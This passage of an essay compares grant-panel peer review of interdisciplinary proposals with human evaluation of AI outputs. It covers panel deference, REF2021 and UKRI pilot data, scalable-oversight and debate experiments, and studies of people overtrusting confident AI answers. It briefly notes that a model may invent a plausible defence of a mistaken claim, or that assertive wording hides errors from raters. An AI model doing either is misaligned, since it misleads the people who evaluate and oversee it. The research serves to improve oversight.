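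On an earlier panel, one interviewee had refused to score a proposal from an unfamiliar field because any score would only have copied the lead reviewer's. Abstaining is more informative than giving a middling or copied score. If four of seven panelists abstain, the panel knows how little expertise it has, whereas seven similar scores would suggest a solid consensus.

### What deference does to the numbers

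Suppose five reviewers score a proposal independently. Each is right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The error of their average score then has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, because their errors partly cancel out. If four of them instead copy the fifth, all five scores agree perfectly, but the average is just the fifth reviewer's score, and its error still has a standard deviation of 1 point.

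Most deference is less extreme. Let each of the four give a weight of w to the specialist's score and 1 − w to their own. The error of the average is then

error = √((1 + 4w)² + 4(1 − w)²) / 5

and the differences between the five scores shrink to 1 − w times their original size.

| Weight on the specialist's score | Remaining disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.45 |
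| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

As panel members defer more, they agree more and their average score becomes less accurate. An outsider who sees only the final scores would probably make the mistake of trusting the panel that deferred most. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same problem in crowds, where people who learn one another's estimates can appear to agree on a value far from the truth.

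This example understates the case for deference because it assumes that the specialist is no more accurate than anyone else. If the others' errors are more than about two and a half times as large as the specialist's, copying the specialist is more accurate than taking a simple average. For example, if the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the specialist and 3 for each of the others, the simple average has an error of 1.22 and copying has an error of 1.

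But the panel could do better still by collecting independent scores and giving the specialist's score nine times the weight of each other score, which would reduce the error to 0.83. In practice nobody knows the right weights. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent and average zero. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* identifies both assumptions behind the usual case for averaging. Outsiders who all miss the same flaw violate both, and copying the specialist may then be the better choice.

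Evidence from real grant applications suggests that panels can reach agreement without getting closer to the truth. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion, and agreement within panels was 0.67 afterwards. Between panels, it was −0.05. If discussion had brought each panel closer to the applications' true quality, it should also have brought the panels closer to one another, but each seems to have reached its own consensus. The data come from only four panels, and agreement between them would also be low if the applications were all about equally good.

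Deference can also undermine a funder's attempt to make scores more reliable by adding reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in single scores, depending on the funder. For the average score to reach 75%, a common standard for good reliability, a funder would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers. Fourteen people who follow one spokesperson don't meet that requirement because their scores aren't independent. Hesselberg and colleagues also warn that very high agreement could mean that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

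### The field of the reviewer and the score

If a panel follows its specialist, the score depends on the specialist's field. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from REF2021, the British national research assessment that helps determine universities' public funding. It had separate panels for 34 broad fields, and co-authors at different universities could submit the same article to different panels. *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 8,015 such articles. Two assessors from the relevant field agreed on each score, using a four-point scale.

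Panels in different fields gave the same article the same score 58.9% of the time. Articles that many co-authors submitted tended to get more consistent scores, perhaps because they were clearly excellent. Thelwall and colleagues therefore estimated that, for an ordinary article with one submission, scores would agree 53% of the time between fields and 70% of the time within a field. Two articles picked at random would have the same score 38.5% of the time, so agreement between fields exceeds chance by only about half as much as agreement within a field.

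The 70% figure is a weak estimate. Most panels gave nearly identical scores to duplicate copies of an article, apparently because they had checked for duplicates. Thelwall and colleagues therefore had to rely on 44 articles in archaeology, and they call their inferences about agreement tenuous. Many of the articles may also not be interdisciplinary, since an economist in a business school might submit ordinary economics to the business panel.

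The differences in strictness are better established. When Clinical Medicine and another panel gave an article different scores, Clinical Medicine's was 0.56 points lower on average, across 1,522 such cases. The panel for sport, leisure and tourism scored articles 0.55 points higher on average than other panels when they differed. If we include the articles on which the panels agreed, these gaps shrink to about 0.2 and 0.3 points. That is a small difference for any one article, but it could easily decide a close competition. A grant panel assessing a study of exercise after heart attacks might give it a lower score if it defers to the cardiologist than if it defers to the sport scientist.

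*Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), an analysis of the UK's Research Excellence Framework, notes that fields may legitimately give the same article different scores because their quality criteria differ. The health panels, for example, could give credit for a study's scale and logistical difficulty, which the guidance for the arts and humanities does not mention. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, an analysis of 39,280 review reports, found that the attention reviewers paid to the official criteria also varied considerably.

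REF2021 required an interdisciplinary article to meet the standards of originality and significance of at least one of its fields. This is sensible, because a statistical method that statisticians find routine may be an advance in archaeology. But it would be a bad rule for deciding whether a claim is true, since excellent genomics can't make up for a mistake in the economics.

### Who is responsible for cross-field claims

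If a panel followed the American rules when it discussed the hospital report, each specialist would have authority over one part, approve it, and defer to the other two specialists on the rest. Nobody would have authority over the claim that the programme gives ten days of usable warning, because that claim doesn't fall within any one discipline. A member who questioned it might seem to be intruding on a colleague's field.

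Laudel explains in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* that interdisciplinary research has no peers in the usual sense, because it combines expertise in new ways. Panelists who defer to a colleague assume that somebody on the panel knows best. For a cross-field claim, this may be false even if every relevant field has an excellent representative.

A meeting still has one advantage over separate reviews, because members can hear one another's reasons. Anyone at the table could notice the problem if the genomicist mentions how long results take and the statistician mentions when the ten days start, but not if both report only that their part is sound. Deference makes these details less likely to come up, since people who intend to accept an expert's verdict have little reason to ask for the numbers behind it.

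The spokesperson on the Australian panels came closest to being responsible for the whole proposal. One member said a spokesperson has to be on top of everything in it, and some spokespeople did extra research to prepare. Someone in this role could compare the sections of the hospital report and find the mismatch. But the spokesperson also had to recommend a verdict, and the others tended to follow it. If the spokesperson missed the mismatch, the rest of the panel would probably miss it too.

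Panels can also agree on a score without resolving the disagreement behind it. In one meeting that Oxley and colleagues describe, outside experts had criticised the scientific quality of a radically interdisciplinary project. One panel member doubted that it would work as the applicants said and suggested a 5. Another thought the experts had judged it too narrowly and suggested a 7. They settled on a little over 6, which may have been fair but left open whether the parts of the project would work together.

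Oxley and Gulbrandsen (2025), in *Variability and negligence*, found that panels gave little weight to a project's likely benefits for society unless this was a separate criterion with a clear weight and the panel scored it together in a structured discussion. Treating cross-field claims the same way may partly remedy their neglect, and some review procedures for interdisciplinary proposals do have separate criteria. But the hospital report would score well on a criterion that covered only how interdisciplinary a project is. To catch the mistake, the criterion would have to be whether the figures that one section takes from another mean the same thing in both.

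## Review procedures designed for interdisciplinary proposals

Some funders have changed their review procedures to give interdisciplinary proposals a fairer chance. They choose reviewers to fit each proposal, train them, let applicants answer questions, or add criteria for how well a project combines its fields. Reviewers and applicants mostly like these changes. Much less evidence shows that the changes improve decisions, because the studies measured scores and opinions, not the quality of the research that followed.

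### Matching reviewers to each proposal

Many funders sort proposals by discipline, so a project that combines physics and chemistry has to compete with pure physics projects in one panel or pure chemistry projects in another. COST, a European programme that pays for networks of researchers, pools proposals from all fields instead. Seeber explains in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with the right expertise.

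Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, analysed 5,330 evaluations of 1,928 COST proposals from 2015 to 2017. A proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect on its score. This held across scientific fields and for reviewers with different expertise, and there was no sign of reviewers defending their discipline's territory. They conclude that interdisciplinary proposals have fewer problems when a funder doesn't organise its evaluation around disciplinary panels.

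That may be right, but the study can't show that the lack of disciplinary panels is the reason. COST evaluated all the proposals in the same way, so there was no comparison group. COST also differs from the Australian competition, where interdisciplinary proposals did worse. It funds networks, which exist to bring people together, so reviewers may see breadth as a strength. Because applicants list several areas, the reviewers may together understand more of the proposal. Either difference could remove the penalty even if disciplinary panels made the decisions.

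COST does use panels, at least in more recent years. According to BELSPO (2021), the Belgian science policy office, three experts assess each proposal remotely and write a joint report. A panel then validates their marks, resolves differences between them and ranks the proposals that pass a threshold. "Panel-free" therefore seems to mean that COST has no disciplinary panels.

Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal chances of funding. Reviewers may give middling marks to the parts of a proposal they don't know well, which can hold back the best interdisciplinary proposals without lowering the average. Seeber writes that interdisciplinary proposals at COST have similar chances of funding to other proposals, but comparing the highest-scoring proposals would be better evidence for this than comparing averages. A funder could test the procedure itself by sending the same proposals to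 both disciplinary panels and individually matched reviewers.

None of the studies in this section tried its procedure on AI outputs, but most of the procedures have a fairly close counterpart in AI evaluation. For example, a developer could list the fields each report covers and recruit evaluators for those fields, instead of sending every report to the same team. The GDPval study similarly matched professionals to tasks, but not for work that needs several kinds of expertise.

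### A trained college of assessors

The British funder UKRI redesigned almost its whole review process for a £65 million pilot. Under its usual rules, a project that crosses the boundaries between research councils needs a lead council that covers at least 51% of it. The pilot required no lead council and accepted only projects that spanned at least two councils. It funded 68 projects over two rounds.

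In *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme*, Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied the pilot using panel scores, observation of meetings, 67 interviews and surveys with 2,274 responses. They judge it a success, but UKRI helped write the evaluation, which is a reason to rely more on its data than on its praise. UKRI has decided not to continue the pilot in its current form, though it plans to reuse parts of it.

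For the pilot, UKRI recruited about 300 assessors with experience of interdisciplinary research from more than 1,300 applicants, and trained them before each stage. It divided research into five broad domains, which makes ten possible pairs, and organised the panels by pair. One pair combined biomedicine with engineering and physical sciences. Applicants first sent a short outline, and the best went on to a full application. Three assessors read each full application closely and introduced it at a panel meeting. UKRI didn't use outside reviewers because it was concerned that untrained individuals would each judge a project from the perspective of a single field.

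The assessors' expertise only roughly matched the applications. Every application had at least one assessor who shared a research area with it, according to data on about two thirds of the assessors. But these areas are very broad, and every application spanned at least two councils. In one survey, 47% of panel members said more than half of their applications fell within their expertise, and another 25% said about half did. Still, 64% were fairly or completely confident about assessing applications outside their immediate expertise, and only 9% had low confidence.

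Such confidence is hard to interpret. Observers noticed that scientists seemed comfortable judging the parts of a project that came from the arts, humanities and social sciences. The observers suspected that some scientists wrongly assumed they fully understood these parts, but had no direct evidence.

The training was popular, but nobody compared trained assessors with untrained ones. In the technical annexes to *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme*, Davé, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that around two thirds of the assessors in the first survey thought more practical examples would increase their confidence. About 79% of the assessors expected the college to ensure fair assessment, but only 45% of applicants expected interdisciplinary research to be assessed fairly. Most of the other applicants were undecided.

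Assessors who had worked in both the sciences and the arts, humanities or social sciences gave lower scores than those who had worked on only one side. Assessors linked to more councils also gave lower scores. Davé and colleagues suggest that people with broader experience are harder to persuade that a project integrates its fields. This fits the medical grant competition, where evaluators closer to a proposal's subject were stricter. But UKRI did not assign assessors at random, so the assessors who gave lower scores may have received weaker applications.

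An earlier procedure, which Laudel studied, went further than training. Peers used it to review proposals from networks of research groups in different specialties. It forced reviewers to learn about other fields and gave applicants more power than usual. Laudel concludes that it probably works only where interdisciplinary research is already common and the fields are not too far apart. That makes sense, because a reviewer can learn the methods of a neighbouring field much faster than those of a distant one. In the invented hospital example, the genomicist and the statistician might learn enough from each other, since studies of wastewater often combine their fields. The health economist would probably find it harder.

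Evaluators of an AI report could learn in the same way if each specialist explained their part to the others before anyone scored it. Having an AI model explain the parts instead would be cheaper, but if the same model had written the report, the evaluators might learn its mistakes. A developer could test either method by planting errors in reports and counting how many of those errors evaluators find outside their own fields, with and without the explanations.

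### Panel discussion and the spread of scores

In the first round of the British pilot, assessors scored the outlines individually, and panel chairs met to settle the cases where scores diverged. In the second round, whole panels discussed the outlines. Davé and colleagues conclude that discussion made the results fairer, but several other things changed at the same time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
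|---|---|---|
| Outlines assessed | 899 | 535 |
| Limit on applications per institution | No | Yes |
| Scores for each outline | Two | One |
| Who settled the scores | Chairs and deputy chairs | The whole panel |
| Full applications assessed | 170 | 98 |
| Projects funded | 36 | 32 |

The assessors also had more experience and better guidance by the second round, so any improvement could have several causes. In a survey, 8 of 15 chairs and deputies agreed that the new meetings were better at identifying strong proposals, as did 5 of the 13 "rovers", who observed several panels to compare them. Most of the others were neutral.

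The main statistical evidence that discussion helps is that final scores varied more between applications than the averages of the three assessors' initial scores did. Davé and colleagues take this as a sign that panels became better at telling applications apart. But an average of three scores nearly always varies less than a single score, because high and low errors partly cancel out.

Suppose that the true quality of applications has a standard deviation of 1 point and that each of three assessors makes an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the average score is then √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.15. If the panel adopted one assessor's score instead, the standard deviation would rise to √2, or about 1.41, but the typical error would also rise, from 0.58 points to 1. The wider spread in the pilot therefore doesn't show whether discussion made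 the scores more or less accurate.

UKRI could learn more by sending some applications to two panels and checking whether the panels agree with each other more after their meetings than before. In the small NIH study, agreement between panels did not increase after the meetings.

Some panels can also be stricter than others. In the pilot, panels sorted applications into bands from A to D, and UKRI could then promote some from Band B to even out success rates across panels. It promoted 33 outlines this way in Round 1, nearly a fifth of the 175 it invited to the next stage. In Round 2 it promoted 12 out of 100, which suggests that the panels had become more consistent. This correction assumes that every panel received equally good applications. A developer comparing scores from different teams of evaluators could avoid that assumption by giving all the teams a few of the same reports.

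Round 2 also gave each full application two "readers", panel members who joined the discussion without having to introduce the application. Interviewees thought that readers broadened the discussion, but nobody measured their effect separately. A similar reader for the hospital report would read all forty pages and have no section to defend, so they might more easily notice that the sections don't fit together.

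### Letting applicants answer

In the pilot, the three assessors of a full application discussed it on an online message board and agreed on a single list of questions for the applicant. They scored the application only after reading the answers. A single list spares the applicant contradictory demands from reviewers in different fields. Agreeing on it also helps the assessors learn from one another. One panel member gained confidence by asking the other two "naive questions" about the parts they knew better.

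Over 80% of assessors in Round 2 liked this approach. In Round 1, they thought it did at least as much for fair assessment as the panel meeting. Applicants liked it too, and several used their answers to add points that they had left out of the application. (UKRI also sent applicants "clarification statements" after the second outline stage, but these were standard comments that panels picked from a list, not questions to answer.)

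It is unclear how often the answers changed a decision, because assessors gave no score before reading them. The answers could also have made some decisions worse. A persuasive applicant might talk the assessors out of a valid objection, especially if only one of them knows the relevant field.

The counterpart for AI outputs is to ask the model to answer a specialist's objection. This takes little time or effort, and it could expose the error in the hospital report. If the statistician asks when the ten days of warning begin, a correct answer would let the genomicist spot the conflict with the laboratory's delay, but only if the genomicist reads it. A vaguer question, such as whether the model is sure about the ten days, would probably help less, because the model could just repeat its claim.

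One reason to trust a model's answers less than an applicant's is that applicants usually know more about their project than they could fit into the proposal. A model may have nothing to add, and might invent a plausible defence or accept a mistaken objection. Specialists could test for this by raising both valid and mistaken objections and checking whether the model concedes only the valid ones. They should also record their scores before and after reading its answers.

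Researchers have tested a related method in which two AI models argue for different answers to a human judge. The judge starts with a clear disagreement, while a specialist who questions a long report first has to find the weak point.

### Criteria for combining fields

Another approach is to ask reviewers directly how well a project combines its fields. In the first outline stage of the British pilot, assessors gave one score for interdisciplinarity and another for novelty, timeliness and how far the project would advance knowledge. In several panels, the interdisciplinarity scores varied more between applications than the other scores. Davé and colleagues suggest that assessors found this criterion harder to apply, but the applications may simply have differed more in how well they combined fields. Panels told UKRI that many of the weakest applications applied a tool from one field, such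 as AI, to another without integrating the two.

UKRI then switched to a single score that covered all the criteria, which some assessors worried could hide weak interdisciplinarity. FWO, the main Flemish research funder, has its interdisciplinary panel score interdisciplinarity separately, and this score counts for 20% of the total, according to FWO's *Instruction Clip*. A project that scored 9 out of 10 on everything else and 4 on interdisciplinarity would still get 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. A separate score makes the weakness visible, but the project can still win funding unless the funder also sets a minimum for that score.

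The pilot's assessors had the most trouble with "reciprocal benefits", the requirement that each field gain something from the collaboration. Applicants struggled to explain these benefits, and assessors tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt if the rest of the project was well integrated. This criterion matters little for most AI reports. The hospital can decide whether to monitor its wastewater without knowing whether the work benefits genomics or economics as fields.

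In *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues (2024) tested a more detailed list with the Dutch research council, NWO. Its twelve items cover integration, feasibility and scientific impact. One is whether the disciplines do more than work in parallel, and another is whether the project sets aside time for people from different fields to learn from each other. The researchers drew the items from earlier studies and revised them after interviewing nine winners of interdisciplinary grants.

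Seven of the twelve members of a 2018 panel then returned to discuss four proposals again, for about twelve minutes each. They liked having the criteria as a starting point for discussion, but found the list too long to score item by item. Some items were also hard to judge on paper. For example, applicants who are asked on a form how they handle conflict in a team will write what they think the panel wants to hear.

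Schölvinck and colleagues conclude that the criteria improved discussion and decision-making by making explicit what different people meant by interdisciplinary research. It is plausible that the criteria improved discussion, but the evidence doesn't show that they improved decisions, because all four proposals had already won funding and the panel had nothing to decide. Also, no second panel discussed the same proposals without the criteria.

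The panel members also received a measure of how diverse each proposal's references were, calculated much like the index in the study of physics journals. Across 24 funded projects, this measure had a correlation of 0.75 with the diversity of the journals in which each project later published. It therefore seems to predict fairly well how interdisciplinary the results will be, though not how good.

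The members were wary of the citation measure. They did not know what counted as a high value, and they could not tell from the number how a project would combine its fields. They also feared that applicants would try to raise it, as researchers have done with other citation measures. Schölvinck and colleagues concluded that the written criteria were more useful. They note that NWO had already begun to discourage such measures before the session, which may have influenced the members.

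The British evaluation instead measured interdisciplinarity from the language of the applications. By this measure, funded applications were more interdisciplinary than rejected ones. This shows that the panels favoured applications with the kind of description UKRI had asked for, but some applicants may just have been better at writing such descriptions, which an AI model could also easily learn to do.

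The closest counterpart to these criteria for AI outputs is a rubric with items on synthesis, like those in ResearchRubrics. Like a panel's criteria, these items would catch the hospital report's mistake only if they covered how figures pass from one section to another.

### Choosing at random among good proposals

Under partial randomisation, a funder uses ordinary review to find the proposals that are good enough and then draws lots among those it can't rank against each other. In the first round of the pilot, UKRI funded every application in the top band, A*. It had 27 applications in Band A and money for only 18, so it put them in random order and funded the first 18. In the second round, it had enough money for every application in both bands and did not need a draw.

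Choosing among the finalists by a draw is reasonable if small differences in scores mean little, and panels did find it hard to tell an "excellent" 8 from an "outstanding" 9. Most interviewees were in favour, although some applicants thought it unfair. A draw also prevents reviewers from favouring their own field when choosing among the finalists. But it can't correct earlier mistakes. If reviewers give a good proposal a middling score because they understand only half of it, the proposal never enters the draw.

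A draw also lets funders measure the effect of their funding, and they could make more use of this. The 18 winners and nine losers differed only by chance, so comparing what they go on to achieve would show what the funding contributed. Earlier comparisons of funded and unfunded researchers could not rule out that the funded ones were better to begin with. However, 27 applications are too few for a precise answer, and UKRI invited the losers to apply again in the second round. The draw also cannot show whether Band A applications were better than those in Band B. UKRI would have to fund some Band B applications at random to find out.

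The hospital has only one report, so it can't choose by lottery. It could ask the model for five reports and pick one at random, but this would not help if all five made the same mistake. Random selection is more useful to a developer with thousands of reports, for deciding which ones specialists should check thoroughly. If the specialists checked 200 randomly chosen reports from the top-scoring band and found serious errors in 20, the true error rate in that band would probably be between about 6% and 15%. They could also check a random sample from the band below to see whether reports with higher scores had fewer serious errors.

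## People judging AI answers beyond their own knowledge

A funder can usually find reviewers who know at least part of a proposal's subject, but people who use or rate AI answers often know nothing about the topic. Researchers have therefore tested how well people judge answers they could not have written. In two experiments, people who checked a model's answers did no better than if they had accepted them without checking. Non-experts also missed many factual errors, especially when the wording was confident. It is less clear whether they rate answers too highly overall.

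### Checking answers with the model's help

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and said how confident they were, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. They told participants that the model was right most of the time.

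Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have been 75% if they had always accepted the model's answer. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have missed about 100 of the 576 questions the model answered correctly.

Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and m the share of its right answers that people reject by mistake. Their accuracy is then

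accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)r

which is higher than a only if

r/m > a/(1 − a)

For a model that is right 75% of the time, r has to be more than three times m. In this experiment r was about 38% and m about 18%, so the ratio was about two. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. As models improve, people whose ability to spot errors stays the same will increasingly do harm by overruling the model.

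Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. This made no significant difference to their overall improvement, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the finding needs to be replicated.

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and finds that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well for people who know things the model doesn't, but it requires no skill at evaluating the model's arguments and will help less as models learn more.

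People had more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again correct 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list may have been poor, because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

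Ten other people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the scores was 4 to 6 percentage points in the assisted groups, compared with 12 among the ten. Anyone who always copies the model scores 75%, so heavy reliance on it would make people's scores similar. If evaluators rely on the model that heavily, a second one adds little to the first, as with panel members who follow a spokesperson.

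Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching online, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who earned $15 for every correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that confidence rose whenever people found support for any of the model's claims. A reader of the hospital report could make the same mistake by confirming that wastewater gives a signal ten days early and then placing more trust in the conclusion about savings.

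That is plausible, but misleading web pages could also make an unbiased person more confident in a wrong answer. A better test would have people do the same research with and without first seeing the model's answer, and compare how confident they became in that answer. The ten unassisted participants are too few for this comparison.

### Arguments and evidence that did help

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with opposing arguments. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, participants chose between two claims, read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 defended one claim each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single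 copy that argued for one claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Prior beliefs mattered here too, but debate partly overcame them. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges who were less confident at the start gained more from the debate, and high confidence afterwards was a fairly good sign that a judge was right. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

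The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The single adviser in this study had to defend an assigned claim, which was false half the time, whereas the models in *Confirmation bias* gave their own best answer and were right 75% of the time. The first kind of adviser is much easier to improve on. Also, 57.6% is not high. GPT-5.2, one of the judge models Carro and colleagues tested, was right about 85% of the time on questions from the same set before it read any debate. A person who copied GPT-5.2 would have done far better than the human judges. Debate is therefore most useful when there is reason to doubt that a model will give its honest best answer.

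People can also improve accuracy by checking only the answers a model is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. By the formula above, improving on the fact-checker is much easier for these sentences, because at 60.5% accuracy r only has to be about one and a half times m.

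Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when workers saw the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, but this benefit disappeared as they gained practice. When they also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The hospital might learn more from the studies behind the report's figures than from the model's assurance that they are correct. But checking sentences one at a time would not catch a false cross-field claim like the one in the hospital report.

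### Medical and legal advice

Other studies compare laypeople's ratings of AI advice with professionals' judgments. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Four physicians rated the AI answers, of which 56% counted as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

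| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Laypeople rated the less accurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers, which Shekar and colleagues consider dangerous. This is dangerous if the answers were bad, but the "low accuracy" category could include answers that no physician had called wrong. An answer was placed there if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe".

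The physicians who set these labels also seem to have known that the answers came from an AI model, which probably made them harsher. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers well below the doctors' answers, but six other physicians who did not know it found no significant difference in accuracy. The laypeople may therefore have been roughly right that the AI answers were about as good as the doctors'. Some of the doctors' replies were hastily written, and one was full of typing errors.

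More worryingly, laypeople in the study barely distinguished between more and less accurate AI answers. They rated the more accurate ones slightly higher on average, but still called 87% of the less accurate ones valid.

In a further experiment, telling people that all the answers came from a doctor made them trust the highly accurate AI answers more, but not the less accurate ones. Most other ratings barely changed with the label. The doctor label had a much weaker effect than a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper.

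In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers from lawyers and from GPT-4o to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who did not know the source rated the AI advice higher, by 7.23 to 6.74 in a first group of 50 people and by 7.08 to 6.82 in a second group of 78. Among 50 people who knew the source, the ratings did not differ significantly.

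Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so we don't know whether the preference was a mistake. The preference could matter a lot in individual cases. When someone asked about a council that had rejected a coloured metal fence and demanded plain timber, the AI model advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that planning rules normally limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. A reader who doesn't know planning law can see that the two answers differ but can't tell which one to believe.

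The AI answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so the preference can't be due to length. The AI answers were also harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality, as people did with the irrelevant equation in Eriksson's experiment. AI models also tend to sound more certain than lawyers, who are used to hedging.

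### Confident wording, style and length

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested the effect of confidence directly. Crowd workers looked for errors in 1,500 outputs from five AI models. The models had hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, or had no instruction about style. The researchers then carefully checked about 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

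| Tone requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers judged the assertive outputs the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers' figures showed the opposite order. The cautious outputs may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

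The exact order is uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs of each kind, so 24.6% is about 14 outputs, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing. But they found factual errors in about eleven times as many assertive outputs as the crowd workers did, and in fewer than twice as many cautious ones. This is strong evidence that people who don't check carefully miss more errors when the wording is confident.

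Complex language did not have this effect. Crowd workers found factual errors about equally often in simple and complex outputs (5.1% and 4.4%). The researchers found them less often in complex outputs (18.6%) than in simple ones (25.0%), so complexity was a weak sign of accuracy here.

Hosking and colleagues also found something like the halo effect seen in peer review. Crowd workers marked an output as less factual when it answered a different question from the one shown, even though its facts were no worse. Their overall ratings also rose with an output's assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more confident. This is a concern for developers who train models on such ratings.

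The models in this study are now very old, and more recent work on style finds smaller effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses pairs of answers from which a person chose the better one. The chosen answers were consistently but only slightly longer, and length, politeness and emotional tone each explained little of people's choices on its own.

Formatting seems to matter more to model judges than to people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with visual formatting, such as headings and lists, 34 times out of 60 (57%). That result could easily happen by chance if people had no preference. Most of the model judges favoured formatting more strongly.

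Style may have a larger effect when people judge a work as a whole. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), readers judged two sets of notes on offensive language about disability, one by a person and one by an AI model. They agreed with both about equally when they judged the notes sentence by sentence. But when they chose between the complete sets, 43.9% preferred the AI model's and 23.4% the person's. The researchers suggest that the AI notes may have seemed more coherent or better formatted.

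A preference for style isn't always an error, since a clear layout can help a reader. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare AI answers, says that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference and that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting. To separate style from genuine preference, a developer could add factual errors to the better-formatted answer and see whether people still choose it.

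### How these errors compare with those of grant reviewers

Outsiders in the medical grant competition probably gave higher scores because they missed flaws, though the study couldn't show this directly. Hosking and colleagues provide direct evidence of missed flaws in AI outputs. Their crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, whatever the output's tone.

There is little direct evidence that non-experts rate AI answers more leniently than experts do, although missing more errors should make them do so. Hosking and colleagues did not compare the two groups' overall ratings, and the laypeople and physicians in the medical advice study answered different questions. The closest comparison, in *Generics in science communication* (2026), concerns scientific conclusions rather than AI answers. Laypeople rated the conclusions slightly more credible than psychologists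 and biomedical researchers did, but did not differ clearly from other experts. Two AI models rated them more credible still, so replacing lay raters with a model judge would not necessarily make the ratings stricter.

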